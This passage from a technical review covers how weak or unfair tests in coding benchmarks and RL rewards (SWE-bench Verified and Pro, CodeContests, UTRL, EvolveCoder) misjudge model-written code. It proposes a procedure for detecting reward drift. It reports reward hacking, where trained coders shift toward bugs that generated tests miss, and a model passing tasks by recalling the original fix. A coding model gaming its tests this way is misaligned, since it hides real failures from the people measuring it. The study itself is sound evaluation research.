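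Results from other contest benchmarks suggest that false passes probably remain too. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the number of tests increased. CodeHacker's attacks lowered five models' scores by 1.7 to 3.5 points. DeepSeek V3.2's score, for instance, fell from 83.3 to 81.6 percent.

The original tests accepted between 5 and 9 percent of these models' wrong programs, by the calculation used earlier for HumanEval. This estimate is far below the 51 percent implied for GPT-4 on HumanEval, but it may be too low because the attacks targeted human mistakes. Shi and colleagues also emphasise that GPT-5-Mini overtook Gemini 3.0 Flash under the stronger tests, but the change in order means very little because the two models were only 0.2 points apart both before and after.

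### Do better tests produce better models?

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B separately with rewards from CodeContests and from CodeContests+. They first fine-tuned the model on reasoning examples. During reinforcement learning, a program earned 1 point if it passed every test and lost 1 point otherwise. They then scored the models on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025, averaging over 15 answers per problem.

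Cai et al. and Shi et al. ran similar experiments with smaller models. The table gives the LiveCodeBench scores from all three papers, in percent. The papers used different settings and problem sets, so only scores for the same model are comparable.

| Model | Tests used in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | CodeContests | 95.8 | 78.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CodeContests+ | 96.5 | 81.2 | 34.0 |
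| Qwen2.5-7B | CodeContests | 64.7 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CodeContests+, five times | 64.4 | 19.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CodeContests-O | 70.4 | 26.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | CodeContests+ | 94.0 | 58.8 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | CodeContests+ with attacks | 94.0 | 66.2 | 17.1 |

The suite with the higher true negative rate did at least as well in almost every comparison, which is some evidence that better tests help. But the gains for the 32-billion-parameter model are small (0.7, 2.6 and 1.1 points), and averaging over 15 answers doesn't account for variation between training runs.

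The paper is also unclear about whether the two 32B runs used the same problems. One part says they did, but another says that one run used a subset of CodeContests+ on which both rates were at least 90 percent, while the other used the original CodeContests. If the second account is right, better problems could explain some of the gain.

The 4B result is weaker still. The percentages correspond to 126 of 287 problems solved without the attacks and 134 with them, and a difference of eight problems could easily be chance.

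Training on CodeContests-O produced the largest gain. The resulting model solved 34.6 percent of all the problems, compared with 27.1 percent after training on CodeContests. Among the other suites, better rates didn't always lead to a better model. The smallest version of CodeContests+ beats CodeContests on both rates, yet the model trained on it scored 0.6 points lower than the one trained on CodeContests.

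The experiment also suggests that false rejections matter. HardTests and the largest version of CodeContests+ reject nearly the same share of wrong programs, but HardTests accepts far fewer correct ones, and the model trained with it scored 3.1 points lower. This may help explain why contest experiments find gains from better tests while Zhang found no clear harm from MBPP's weak ones. CodeContests fails many correct programs and passes wrong ones, so replacing it reduces both kinds of error in the reward. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of false passes, and none tracks how many wrong programs the reward accepted as training went on.

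### Contest suites as a check for drift

A strong contest suite makes a drop in the number of correct programs easier to see. In the earlier example, a rise in the false-pass rate from 30 to just over 33 percent was enough to hide a 2-point loss. With a suite that accepts 9 percent of wrong programs, the rate would have to rise by almost half, to more than 13 percent, to hide the same loss.

Contest suites also catch mistakes that tests with small inputs rarely expose. If a tester writes only small inputs, the coder can earn its full reward with a program that takes hours on a large one. HumanEval's base tests would seldom reveal this problem, but a suite with inputs that make inefficient programs run slowly would.

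The published rates mostly describe human submissions, and a model trained on generated tests may make a different mix of mistakes. Suppose a suite accepts 2 percent of wrong programs with ordinary bugs and 80 percent of those with some unusual bug. If a tenth of wrong human programs have the unusual bug, the suite's false-pass rate is about 10 percent. If the generated tests used as the reward also miss that bug, and half of the model's wrong programs end up with it, the same suite's false-pass rate rises to 41 percent.

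This concern is realistic because language models write many of the test generators for contest problems, and these generators may miss the same inputs as the tester in a training run. CodeContests-O, CodeHacker and AetherCode reduce the risk by using known wrong programs to find gaps in the tests, but people wrote those programs.

Zhou and colleagues report that, on 720 recent Codeforces problems, AutoCode's suites accepted 1.3 percent of wrong model-written programs and rejected 1.2 percent of correct ones. The rates for human-written programs were 3.7 and 14.1 percent. The two measurements used different problems and different models to write the tests, so the contrast doesn't show that model-written mistakes are easier to catch. The model-written programs also came from a variety of models, not from successive checkpoints of one coder.

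A more direct check would be to attack the coder's own accepted programs from early and late in training, with the same effort per program, and compare how many break. This needs a reference solution for every problem, and the result would only be a lower bound on false passes, since DeepSeek V3.2 failed to break about a third of the wrong programs it attacked. If training made the remaining bugs harder to find, fewer attacks would succeed even if just as many accepted programs were wrong.

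## Repository benchmarks and tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, uses software developers' tests to judge code changes that language models write. Developers mostly write tests to confirm that their own change works, whereas contest organisers write them to judge programs from thousands of strangers. The developers' tests can accept wrong changes and reject correct ones that differ from the developer's own.

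### How SWE-bench judges a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Someone reported a problem (an issue), and a developer fixed it in a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code). According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of edits to the code. It doesn't see the tests or the developer's fix, known as the gold patch.

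The model's patch must then pass every test in two groups. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they should show whether the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group pass before and after the fix, and check that the model's patch hasn't broken anything else.

The developer usually added or edited the tests for the issue in the same pull request as the fix, with only that fix in mind. The tests may therefore miss mistakes that the developer didn't make, or require a function name that the developer happened to choose. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) adds that the evaluation runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that other files test.

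In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), the reviewers flagged 61.1 percent of the tasks for unfair tests, but they looked only for tests that reject valid patches, so tests that accept wrong patches could remain. SWE-bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages, judges patches the same way.

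### Wrong patches that pass

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, give an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve through pairs of x and y values, and the issue asked for it to handle missing values. A coding agent from IBM (a language model that can edit files and run commands) wrote a patch with these lines:

```python
y = data["y"].dropna()
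x = data["x"].dropna()
if x.shape[0] != y.shape[0]:
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The patch removes missing values from each column separately, then stops with an error if the columns have different lengths. SWE-bench's test only covers data in which both values in a pair are missing. Suppose the x values are 1, 2, missing and 4, and the y values are 2, 4, missing and 8. Each column loses its third value, and the other three pairs still match. But if only the third x is missing, the patch is left with three x values and four y values, so it stops with an error. A correct fix would skip the third pair and fit the curve to the rest. Yu, Zhu and colleagues added a test for this case.

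Worse, the patch may create false data points when x and y have missing values in different places. If the x values are 1, 2, missing and 4, and the y values are 2, missing, 6 and 8, each column keeps three values and there is no error. If the rest of the function then pairs them in order, it will match x = 2 with y = 6, a point that was never in the data.

UTBoost finds such cases by having GPT-4o write new tests and running them on the gold patch and on agents' patches that passed the original tests. When the results differed, two authors reviewed the case by hand. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 (16 percent) were wrong.

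*RoboBugBench* and other papers cite UTBoost's larger total of 345 wrong patches. That total also covers another subset, SWE-bench Lite. Weak tests explain only some of the 345, since others passed because SWE-bench's software misread the test logs.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched Verified again with a more elaborate method and found far more. In the first of its two stages, GPT-5 writes tests from the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and loosens any that depend on the gold patch's details. Code analysis then finds the lines that affect or depend on the changed lines, and GPT-5 writes more tests for those that no test has run.

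In the second stage, GPT-5 writes variants of the gold patch that contain subtle mistakes but pass the original tests. Language models vote on whether each variant behaves differently from the gold patch. If a faulty variant also passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If an equivalent variant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 (about 20 percent) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard, while UTBoost's tests rejected 105. With SWE-ABS, the agents' average success rate fell by 14.6 points, and the leader fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which put it in fifth place. The first tests that GPT-5 wrote already lowered the average by 10.3 points, so most of the drop didn't require the rest of the method.

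Some of the rejected patches may be correct. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 tasks with tests that required something specific to the gold patch, and corrected those tests by hand. They describe this as a false-negative rate of 10.6 percent. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 53 out of 500 is the share of tasks with faulty new tests, not the share of correct patches that those tests reject. Without the 53 tasks, the average drop is still 11.2 points.

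Even the paper's main example is arguable. The task, from an issue in Django, a framework for building websites, was to pass a database password through an environment variable. The gold patch first converts the password to text. Twenty-five of the agents' patches don't, and they fail a new test in which the password isn't text. But the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention such passwords, so one could also call the new test too strict.

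*SWE-Proof* (2026) fails a patch if an audit finds any input on which it behaves differently from the gold patch. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 85.0 percent on Verified's tests and 58.2 percent by this stricter standard. Some patches may fail because of behaviour that the issue didn't specify, so the 27-point gap probably overstates the number of wrong patches.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks accept at least one deliberately wrong patch. Of 49 tasks from Verified, 14 did (28.5 percent). Rajan also sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and got usable patches for 16 of them. Four of those 16 tasks accepted a wrong patch (25 percent).

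These samples are small. For 14 tasks out of 49, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 18 to 42 percent, and all the weak Verified tasks came from two projects. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. On Verified, the first round found 9 weak tasks (18.4 percent) and two more rounds found another 5. The R2E-Gym tasks got only one attempt each, so more attempts might have raised their rate too. None of these figures is a false-pass rate, because a task counts as weak even if its tests catch every wrong patch but one.

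Rajan also analyzed 134 submissions to the Verified leaderboard and found that they scored 14 points higher on the weak tasks than on others of similar difficulty. This fits the idea that weak tests inflate scores, but it is less certain than the number of submissions suggests because all 134 attempted the same 49 tasks. The weak tasks may also be easier in ways that the difficulty ratings missed.

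Rajan then had a language model write stronger tests for 11 tasks that the audit had marked for repair. Of the 105 new tests, 65 failed on the gold patch. One required Django's `escape` function to turn HTML codes back into ordinary characters, which is the opposite of what the function does. A second language model, which read the tests without running them, had approved this test and others like it. Rajan could discard the faulty tests because every task had a gold patch, which is often missing when generated tests are used as rewards.

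### Correct patches that fail

Developers' tests also reject correct code, sometimes even when the reference solution is right. Most of the faulty tests in MBPP+ came from wrong reference solutions, but a SWE-bench test can accept a correct gold patch and still reject every other correct patch.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4 percent of the tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced implementation details. In 18.8 percent, they checked for behaviour the description didn't mention, and the other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

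One of these tasks, from the code checker pylint, requires diagrams to show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails before any test can run. Another task, from the mathematics library sympy, comes from a pull request that fixed three issues with one function. The tests cover all three issues, although the description mentions only one.

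OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are a common reason for failing, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to Verified as a whole. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the 500. The true number could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362.

After the audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of Pro's public tasks are broken. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent of the 731). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, which gave 249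 (34.1 percent).

Because the filter covered every task, the 30 percent describes the whole public set, apart from any faults the filter missed. It includes tasks whose tests check too little as well as those with unfair tests. The agents judged checking too little to be the main fault in 4.1 percent of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4 percent. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66 percent. This larger figure also includes tasks whose instructions gave away part of the solution.

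*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) looks for one kind of faulty test, the overspecified test, which rejects a reasonable correct fix because it checks a detail that the description leaves open. For example, a Django issue describes a date field that crashes when someone enters a very large year. The test requires the code to return exactly `"0-0-0"`. A patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

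Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests, and flagged a task if both models found it overspecified. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, this method flagged 89 percent of the overspecified ones and 4 percent of the others. Most of those tasks were clear cases, so the models may do worse on borderline ones. The method flagged 23 percent of the 500 tasks in Verified and 35 percent of the 731 in Pro.

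The top 30 agents solved an average of 31 percent of the flagged Verified tasks and 88 percent of the rest. To test whether unfair tests caused this gap, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests on the flagged tasks. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the issue itself, and 61 percent passed. As a control, they had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29 percent of the failed patches on those tasks passed.

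The control shows that some patches will pass whenever tests are loosened. One loosened test accepts any absolute path that names pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, although nothing in the issue supports that location. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their estimate of 33 to 60 extra solved tasks per agent as an upper bound.

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) measures this trade-off for tests that a language model wrote. On 30 tasks, the first versions of the tests rejected 68 percent of one model's correct patches and 81 percent of another's. Revising the tests cut these rates by 34 and 32 points, but raised the false-pass rates by 16 and 18 points.

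### Two errors in one score

Let r be the false-rejection rate, the share of correct patches that the tests refuse. With c as the share of patches that are correct and f as the false-pass rate, the earlier formula for a score becomes

$$s = c(1-r) + (1-c)f$$

If the false rejection rate r and the false pass rate f stay constant, the score changes by 1 − r − f times the change in c, the share of patches that are correct. False rejections therefore make the score understate real changes, just as false passes do. With r at 10 percent and f at 15 percent, a 10-point drop in c lowers the score by 7.5 points.

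The score equals c when the tests reject as many correct patches as they accept wrong ones. It can then look accurate at one point in training and hide a large change later, as in this invented example with 100 tasks:

| Model | Correct patches | Correct but rejected | Wrong but accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 6 (r = 10%) | 6 (f = 15%) | 60 |
| After training with a drifting reward | 50 | 5 (r = 10%) | 15 (f = 30%) | 60 |
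| After training with a sound reward | 70 | 14 (r = 20%) | 4 (f = 13%) | 60 |

The sound reward has produced 20 more correct patches than the drifting one, but the scores are the same. Plausibly, r rises as a model improves, because the extra tasks the model solves will tend to be harder. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 13 percent of the Verified tasks that developers thought would take under 15 minutes to fix, and 58 percent of those they thought would take over an hour.

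*CodeAssay* (2026) corrected its benchmark's tests and descriptions, then regraded 1,890 stored programs. The verdict changed for 170 of them (9 percent), with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The overall pass rate moved by only 0.2 points because the errors nearly cancelled out.

Something similar may be true of SWE-bench Verified. The top-ranked agent in the SWE-ABS comparison had passed 394 of the 500 tasks. SWE-ABS rejected 83 of those patches, while Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests accepted 45 of the agent's patches that had failed. If all these verdicts are right, 356 of its patches are correct, or 71 percent, with r at 13 percent and f at 58 percent. If only half of the verdicts in each direction are right, 75 percent are correct, with r at 6 percent and f at 33 percent. In either case, the published score of 78.8 percent is within 8 points of the true share of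 correct patches, even though the tests accept a third or more of the wrong ones.

The false-rejection rate can also fall because a model remembers the original fix, without any gain in ability. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. The tests for one of them require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in version 4.1. In the first row of the table, a fall in r from 10 to 5 percent would raise the score from 60 to 63 with no increase in correct patches.

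Training on developers' tests might have the same effect by rewarding a model for guessing the details that developers tend to choose. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set built like SWE-bench. For 1,091 of them (48 percent), a language model's patch followed the description but failed the tests, and at least one of two auditing systems judged that the tests had rejected a correct solution.

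This complicates the comparison with a control run. Suppose one coder trains on generated tests and the control trains on SWE-Gym's tests. The control may learn to match developers' unstated choices, which would lower its false-rejection rate on SWE-bench. It could then score higher than the other coder even if both wrote the same number of correct patches, making the generated-test reward look worse than it is.

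## Measuring the generated tests directly

A benchmark score can make a generated-test reward look better or worse than it is, because the score also depends on the coder and on the benchmark's own tests. Running the generated tests on programs already known to be correct or wrong measures the tests more directly. Papers on test generation do this in four main ways, and a tester that does well by one measure can do badly by another.

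### Agreement with a reference solution

The simplest way to measure generated tests is to run each one on a reference solution and report the share the solution passes. This finds tests with wrong expected outputs, but it doesn't show whether the tests catch mistakes.

Suppose a tester writes three tests for a program that computes the mean of a list, and we try them on three wrong programs. One rounds the mean down, one returns the first item, and one returns the median.

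| Test | Reference | Rounds down | First item | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mean([4])` is 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `mean([1, 2, 3, 8])` is 3.5 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| `mean([4])` is 5 | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The trivial test, which checks that `mean([4])` returns 4, agrees with the reference but rejects none of the wrong programs. The test with four numbers rejects all three. The test that expects 5 also rejects all three, but only because its expected output is wrong, so it would reject every correct program too.

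Rewarding a tester for writing tests that correct code passes can push it towards trivial tests. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, gave a small tester this reward, plus a bonus for running more of the code's branches. The tester still mostly wrote ordinary cases and missed boundary conditions. They then made the bonus rise steeply near full coverage, which shifted the tester's focus towards branches that are hard to reach.

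A test can also agree with the reference and still be unfair. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting test that requires items with equal sort keys to be in the same order as in the reference's output, although the description doesn't specify their order.

### Rejecting known wrong programs

The next measure requires programs labelled correct or wrong. It gives the true positive and true negative rates described earlier for contest suites. Liang and colleagues recommend reporting both rates together, using wrong programs kept out of the tester's training.

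Researchers should calculate these rates for whole suites if the reward requires a program to pass every test. Such a reward can reject many correct programs even when most of the tests are right, as with ZeroCoder's simpler baselines.

As with contest suites, the rates depend on which wrong programs are in the collection. A collection from an early version of the coder may be a poor sample of the mistakes it makes later.

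### Catching seeded bugs

Mutation testing measures the share of a reference solution's mutants that fail the generated tests, so it doesn't require collecting wrong programs. It can reveal weak tests that agreement misses, as it did for the untrained tester in Fan and colleagues' work.

Some mutants are still correct, though. In a function that finds the largest number in a list, replacing `>` with `≥` doesn't change the result, so no correct test can catch that mutant. A test with a wrong expected output will "catch" it along with all the others, so researchers should remove wrong tests before counting caught mutants.

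Mutants can also differ from a model's own mistakes, as Liu and colleagues showed with smaller versions of HumanEval+. A high mutation score is therefore only modest evidence that a reward will catch the coder's mistakes.

### Choosing the best of several programs

For this measure, a model writes several programs for each problem, and the one that passes the most generated tests is chosen. The score is how often the chosen program is correct according to trusted tests. Useful comparisons are choosing a program at random, which on average gives the model's pass@1, and choosing with the trusted tests instead.

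Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write 32 programs for each of their contest problems, and about 8 percent of the programs were correct. Choosing among them with tests from the trained UTRL tester gave a correct program for 14.9 percent of the problems, while choosing with the benchmark's own tests gave one for 21.0 percent. The generated tests thus achieved about half of the benchmark tests' improvement over picking a program at random.

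A test suite that can identify the correct program among several candidates can still be a poor reward. Suppose one test in a suite of ten is wrong, a correct program passes the other nine, and every wrong program passes six or fewer. Choosing the program that passes the most tests selects the correct one, but a reward that requires passing all ten gives that program zero.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, derive a limit on how often this kind of selection fails. Let α be the probability that a test disagrees with the reference. For each wrong program, consider the probability that a test accepts the reference and rejects that program, and let δ be the lowest of these probabilities. If δ is greater than α, at least one program is correct and the tests are independent, then the probability of choosing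 a wrong program from N candidates with K tests is at most

$$(N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

The formula gives a reason to pursue both correct tests (a low α) and demanding ones (a high δ), but the guarantee is weak in practice. With 16 programs and 16 tests, as in some of Xu and colleagues' experiments, the limit is below 100 percent only if δ exceeds α by more than 0.58. Also, δ depends on the wrong program hardest to catch. If a single wrong program passes every correct test the tester writes, δ is zero and the guarantee no longer applies, however well the tests catch the others.

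The measures can also rank testers differently. Lee and colleagues scored programs with generated tests and with human-written tests, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A tester trained to imitate human tests reached 0.52, and one trained on a stronger model's tests and reasoning reached 0.60. Yet the tester that imitated human tests was better at picking correct programs. They suggest that this tester wrote a few very demanding tests, while the other's tests were spread more evenly from easy to fairly hard.

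### Rewarding correct and demanding tests

Lee and colleagues' UTRL rewards its tester for both properties. The tester earns one reward for catching the coder's programs and another for validity. The validity reward is the number of its tests that the reference passes, divided by the total number of tests or by a set minimum, whichever is larger. If that minimum were ten, a suite of one correct test would score 0.1 instead of 1. When Lee and colleagues removed the minimum, the tester ended up writing very few tests, and those were trivial. When they removed the whole validity reward, more than half of its tests were invalid, compared with less than 35 percent under the full reward. Even the full method therefore relies on the reference to remove many wrong tests.

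Training raised the 4-billion-parameter tester's rank correlation with human-written tests from 0.50 to 0.74, about the same as GPT-4.1's 0.73. Lee and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter tester on CURE's training problems for a direct comparison. The correlations were close (0.59 for UTRL and 0.58 for CURE), but using UTRL's tests to choose among Qwen3-8B's 32 candidates yielded a correct program for 14.1 percent of problems, compared with 9.7 percent using CURE's.

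Xu and colleagues target the same two properties in turn. In their method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), one model acts as coder and tester, and the tester sees the problem and a program to test. In the first stage, a test earns 1 point if it agrees with the reference and isn't copied from the problem's examples. In the second stage, it must also reject a specific wrong program that the coder wrote recently.

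The first stage is needed because an untrained tester rarely writes a test that meets both conditions. When Xu and colleagues used the second-stage reward from the start, the tester received almost no reward for many steps and learned little. They therefore switched to the second stage only when about 75 percent of the tests were correct, which took 200 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Training with the first stage alone modestly improved program selection.

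The table shows the larger model's results in percent. The "chosen" columns show results when the model's own generated tests are used to pick from 16 programs on TACO and 32 on LiveCodeBench. The model in the middle row was trained to imitate examples from an even larger model, including tests that exposed wrong programs.

| Training | TACO, pass@1 | TACO, chosen | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, chosen |
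|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 18.7 | 28.6 | 43.0 |
| Imitation | 18.9 | 27.3 | 32.1 | 44.7 |
| TCS | 24.1 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 48.8 |

TCS has the best score in every column, but these figures don't isolate the quality of its tests because each row also uses different programs. The gain from selecting programs with tests rises from 4.3 to 11.3 points on TACO and falls from 14.5 to 11.8 on LiveCodeBench. A coder that is already right more often leaves less for selection to improve. A fair comparison of testers has to use the same programs. Xu and colleagues made that comparison with programs from several strong outside models, and the TCS tests picked better programs than those models' own tests did.

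Both methods need a reference solution for every training problem. TCS also rewards the coder using only the dataset's tests, not the generated ones. Its results show that a tester can learn to write better tests, but not that those tests would remain a reliable reward.

### A fixed tester and a changing coder

UTRL does reward its coder with generated tests, and its results allow a rough estimate of how quickly the false-pass rate can rise. By the end of the tester's first round of training, its tests rejected about 63 percent of the coder's programs. Lee and colleagues then paused the tester's training and trained the coder to pass its tests. When they resumed training the tester, its tests rejected only about 37 percent of the newly trained coder's programs.

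Some of this fall is desirable, since correct programs should pass. Only about 14 percent of the trained coder's programs were correct by the official tests, however. If the generated tests accepted all of those, they also accepted roughly 49 of the other 86 programs in every hundred, a false-pass rate of 57 percent. Under the same assumption, the false-pass rate before the coder's training was at most about 37 percent, because the tests then accepted about 37 percent of all programs.

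On these figures, the false-pass rate rose by at least 20 points although the tester hadn't changed. This is approximate because the 14 percent may come from a slightly different point in training. Still, we would expect such a rise if the coder had moved towards mistakes that the tests miss. It happened even though checking against a reference solution had removed every wrong expected output.

A second round of training helped the tester partly catch up. The share of programs it rejected rose from 37.5 to 44.7 percent, and its tests improved at picking correct programs by about 0.9 points on average. A tester therefore needs wrong programs from the current coder, which TCS provides by keeping only programs from recent training steps.

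### Harder tests without a reference solution

*EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made tests more demanding without checking them against a reference. It used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite about 30,000 problems from public datasets as harder problems, each with about 20 tests. The original solutions may not solve the rewritten problems, so they can't show which tests are right.

For each problem, eight open models wrote eight programs each, for a total of 64. Over three rounds, a language model used the results of some of these programs to write new tests in two ways. In one, it received two of the most successful programs and three that behaved very differently, and was asked for cases that the existing tests missed. In the other, it received five programs with nearly identical results and was asked for tests that only some would pass.

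Ruan and colleagues then removed any test that fewer than 10 percent of the programs passed, because such a test was probably wrong. *ACE* (2026) uses a milder rule, removing only tests that every program fails. Both rules rely on agreement among programs, so they can remove correct tests and keep wrong ones. If only 5 of the 64 programs handle an edge case correctly, EvolveCoder's 10 percent rule removes a correct test for it. A wrong test can also stay if 20 programs share the misreading behind it.

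The average number of tests per problem rose from 10.8 to 35.0, and the programs' pass@1 fell from 43.8 to 31.2 percent. The fall shows that the tests became stricter, but they could be rejecting more correct programs as well as more wrong ones. If one test in a hundred were wrong and the errors were independent, 10 percent of problems would have a wrong test before the increase and 30 percent after it. That alone could lower pass@1 to about 34 percent. The filter probably removes many such tests, but Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee the rest are correct.

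They also trained Qwen3-4B on the tests from each round. Its average score over several benchmarks was 44.8 before training, 46.6 after training on the initial tests and 49.0 after training on the final ones. This is some evidence that the later tests were better overall, although the figures appear to come from one run per round.

Easy benchmarks show little of the benefit of the later tests. Training on the final tests instead of the initial ones raised the average over HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions by only 0.7 points, from 88.3 to 89.0. It raised the score on LiveCodeBench by 3.7 points and on Aider Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, by 3.0.

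### A procedure for monitoring drift

The following procedure is a synthesis of the evidence so far. None of the papers tests it as a whole.

1. **Keep a trusted suite out of training.** It should not affect rewards, recalibrate a selector or help choose a checkpoint. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, warn that reusing the same tests for updates, selection and final reporting can make adaptation to those tests look like general progress. The ten labelled problems that ZeroCoder uses for recalibration would therefore not qualify. The suite should cover some training problems too, since the coder may exploit the reward most on problems it has practised.

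2. **Score the same programs three times.** At every checkpoint, run one set of the coder's programs against the current generated tests, the benchmark's base tests and the trusted suite. Save the programs and tests for later comparisons.

3. **Track false passes and false rejections separately.** Divide false passes by the number of wrong programs and false rejections by the number of correct ones. A single agreement rate could stay level while one error grew and the other shrank.

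4. **Compare with a run rewarded by trusted tests.** Use checkpoints where both coders have the same share of correct programs, because stronger coders can make mistakes that are harder to catch.

5. **Check a sample of disagreements by hand.** Include programs from every checkpoint, since the trusted suite may have faults. An audit before training, like Zhang's, can show which problems to check first.

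6. **Refresh the labelled wrong programs.** Add mistakes from the current coder, but keep the original collection as well. If the tests catch fewer of the new programs and just as many of the old ones, the coder has probably changed more than the tester.

Measuring the generated tests directly requires trusted labels at every checkpoint, so it is practical only for a sample of problems. The labels can still reveal a failing reward on that sample without affecting training.

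### Three checkpoints in an invented example

Suppose a coder writes four programs for each of 250 problems at three checkpoints, and the base tests never reject a correct program.

| Result for 1,000 programs | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by the trusted suite | 500 | 530 | 520 |
| Wrong by the trusted suite | 500 | 470 | 480 |
| False passes, generated tests | 100 (20%) | 141 (30%) | 192 (40%) |
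| False rejections, generated tests | 50 (10%) | 53 (10%) | 52 (10%) |
| Share passing the generated tests | 55.0% | 61.8% | 66.0% |
| False passes, base tests | 150 (30%) | 141 (30%) | 180 (37.5%) |
| Base-test score | 65.0% | 67.1% | 70.0% |

The base-test score rises steadily while the generated tests' false-pass rate doubles. Between the middle and end of training, the number of correct programs falls by 10, but the base tests accept 39 more wrong ones, so the score still rises. Someone who saw only the base score would probably let training continue.

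The loss of 10 correct programs could be due to chance, but the doubling of the false-pass rate is unlikely to be. Programs for the same problem often share mistakes, so the 1,000 programs provide less evidence than 1,000 independent ones would. Even if they provided only as much as 250 independent programs, the standard error of the change in the rate would be about 6 points, well below the 20-point rise.

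Suppose the control run also reaches 52 percent correct, and the final generated tests accept 24 percent of its wrong programs. The coder's greater strength then explains little of the rise to 40 percent. Suppose also that the tests saved at the start accept 37 percent of the final coder's wrong programs. Those tests can't have become easier, so most of the rise comes from changes in the coder's mistakes.

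The hand check could still change this conclusion. If reviewers examine 60 of the 192 final false passes and find that 45 are truly wrong, scaling up gives 144 false passes among 432 wrong programs, or 33 percent. If three quarters of the initial false passes were also truly wrong, the initial rate was 16 percent, and the rate has still doubled. But if only 24 of the 60 were truly wrong, the final rate would be about 21 percent, and most of the apparent drift would have come from faults in the trusted suite.
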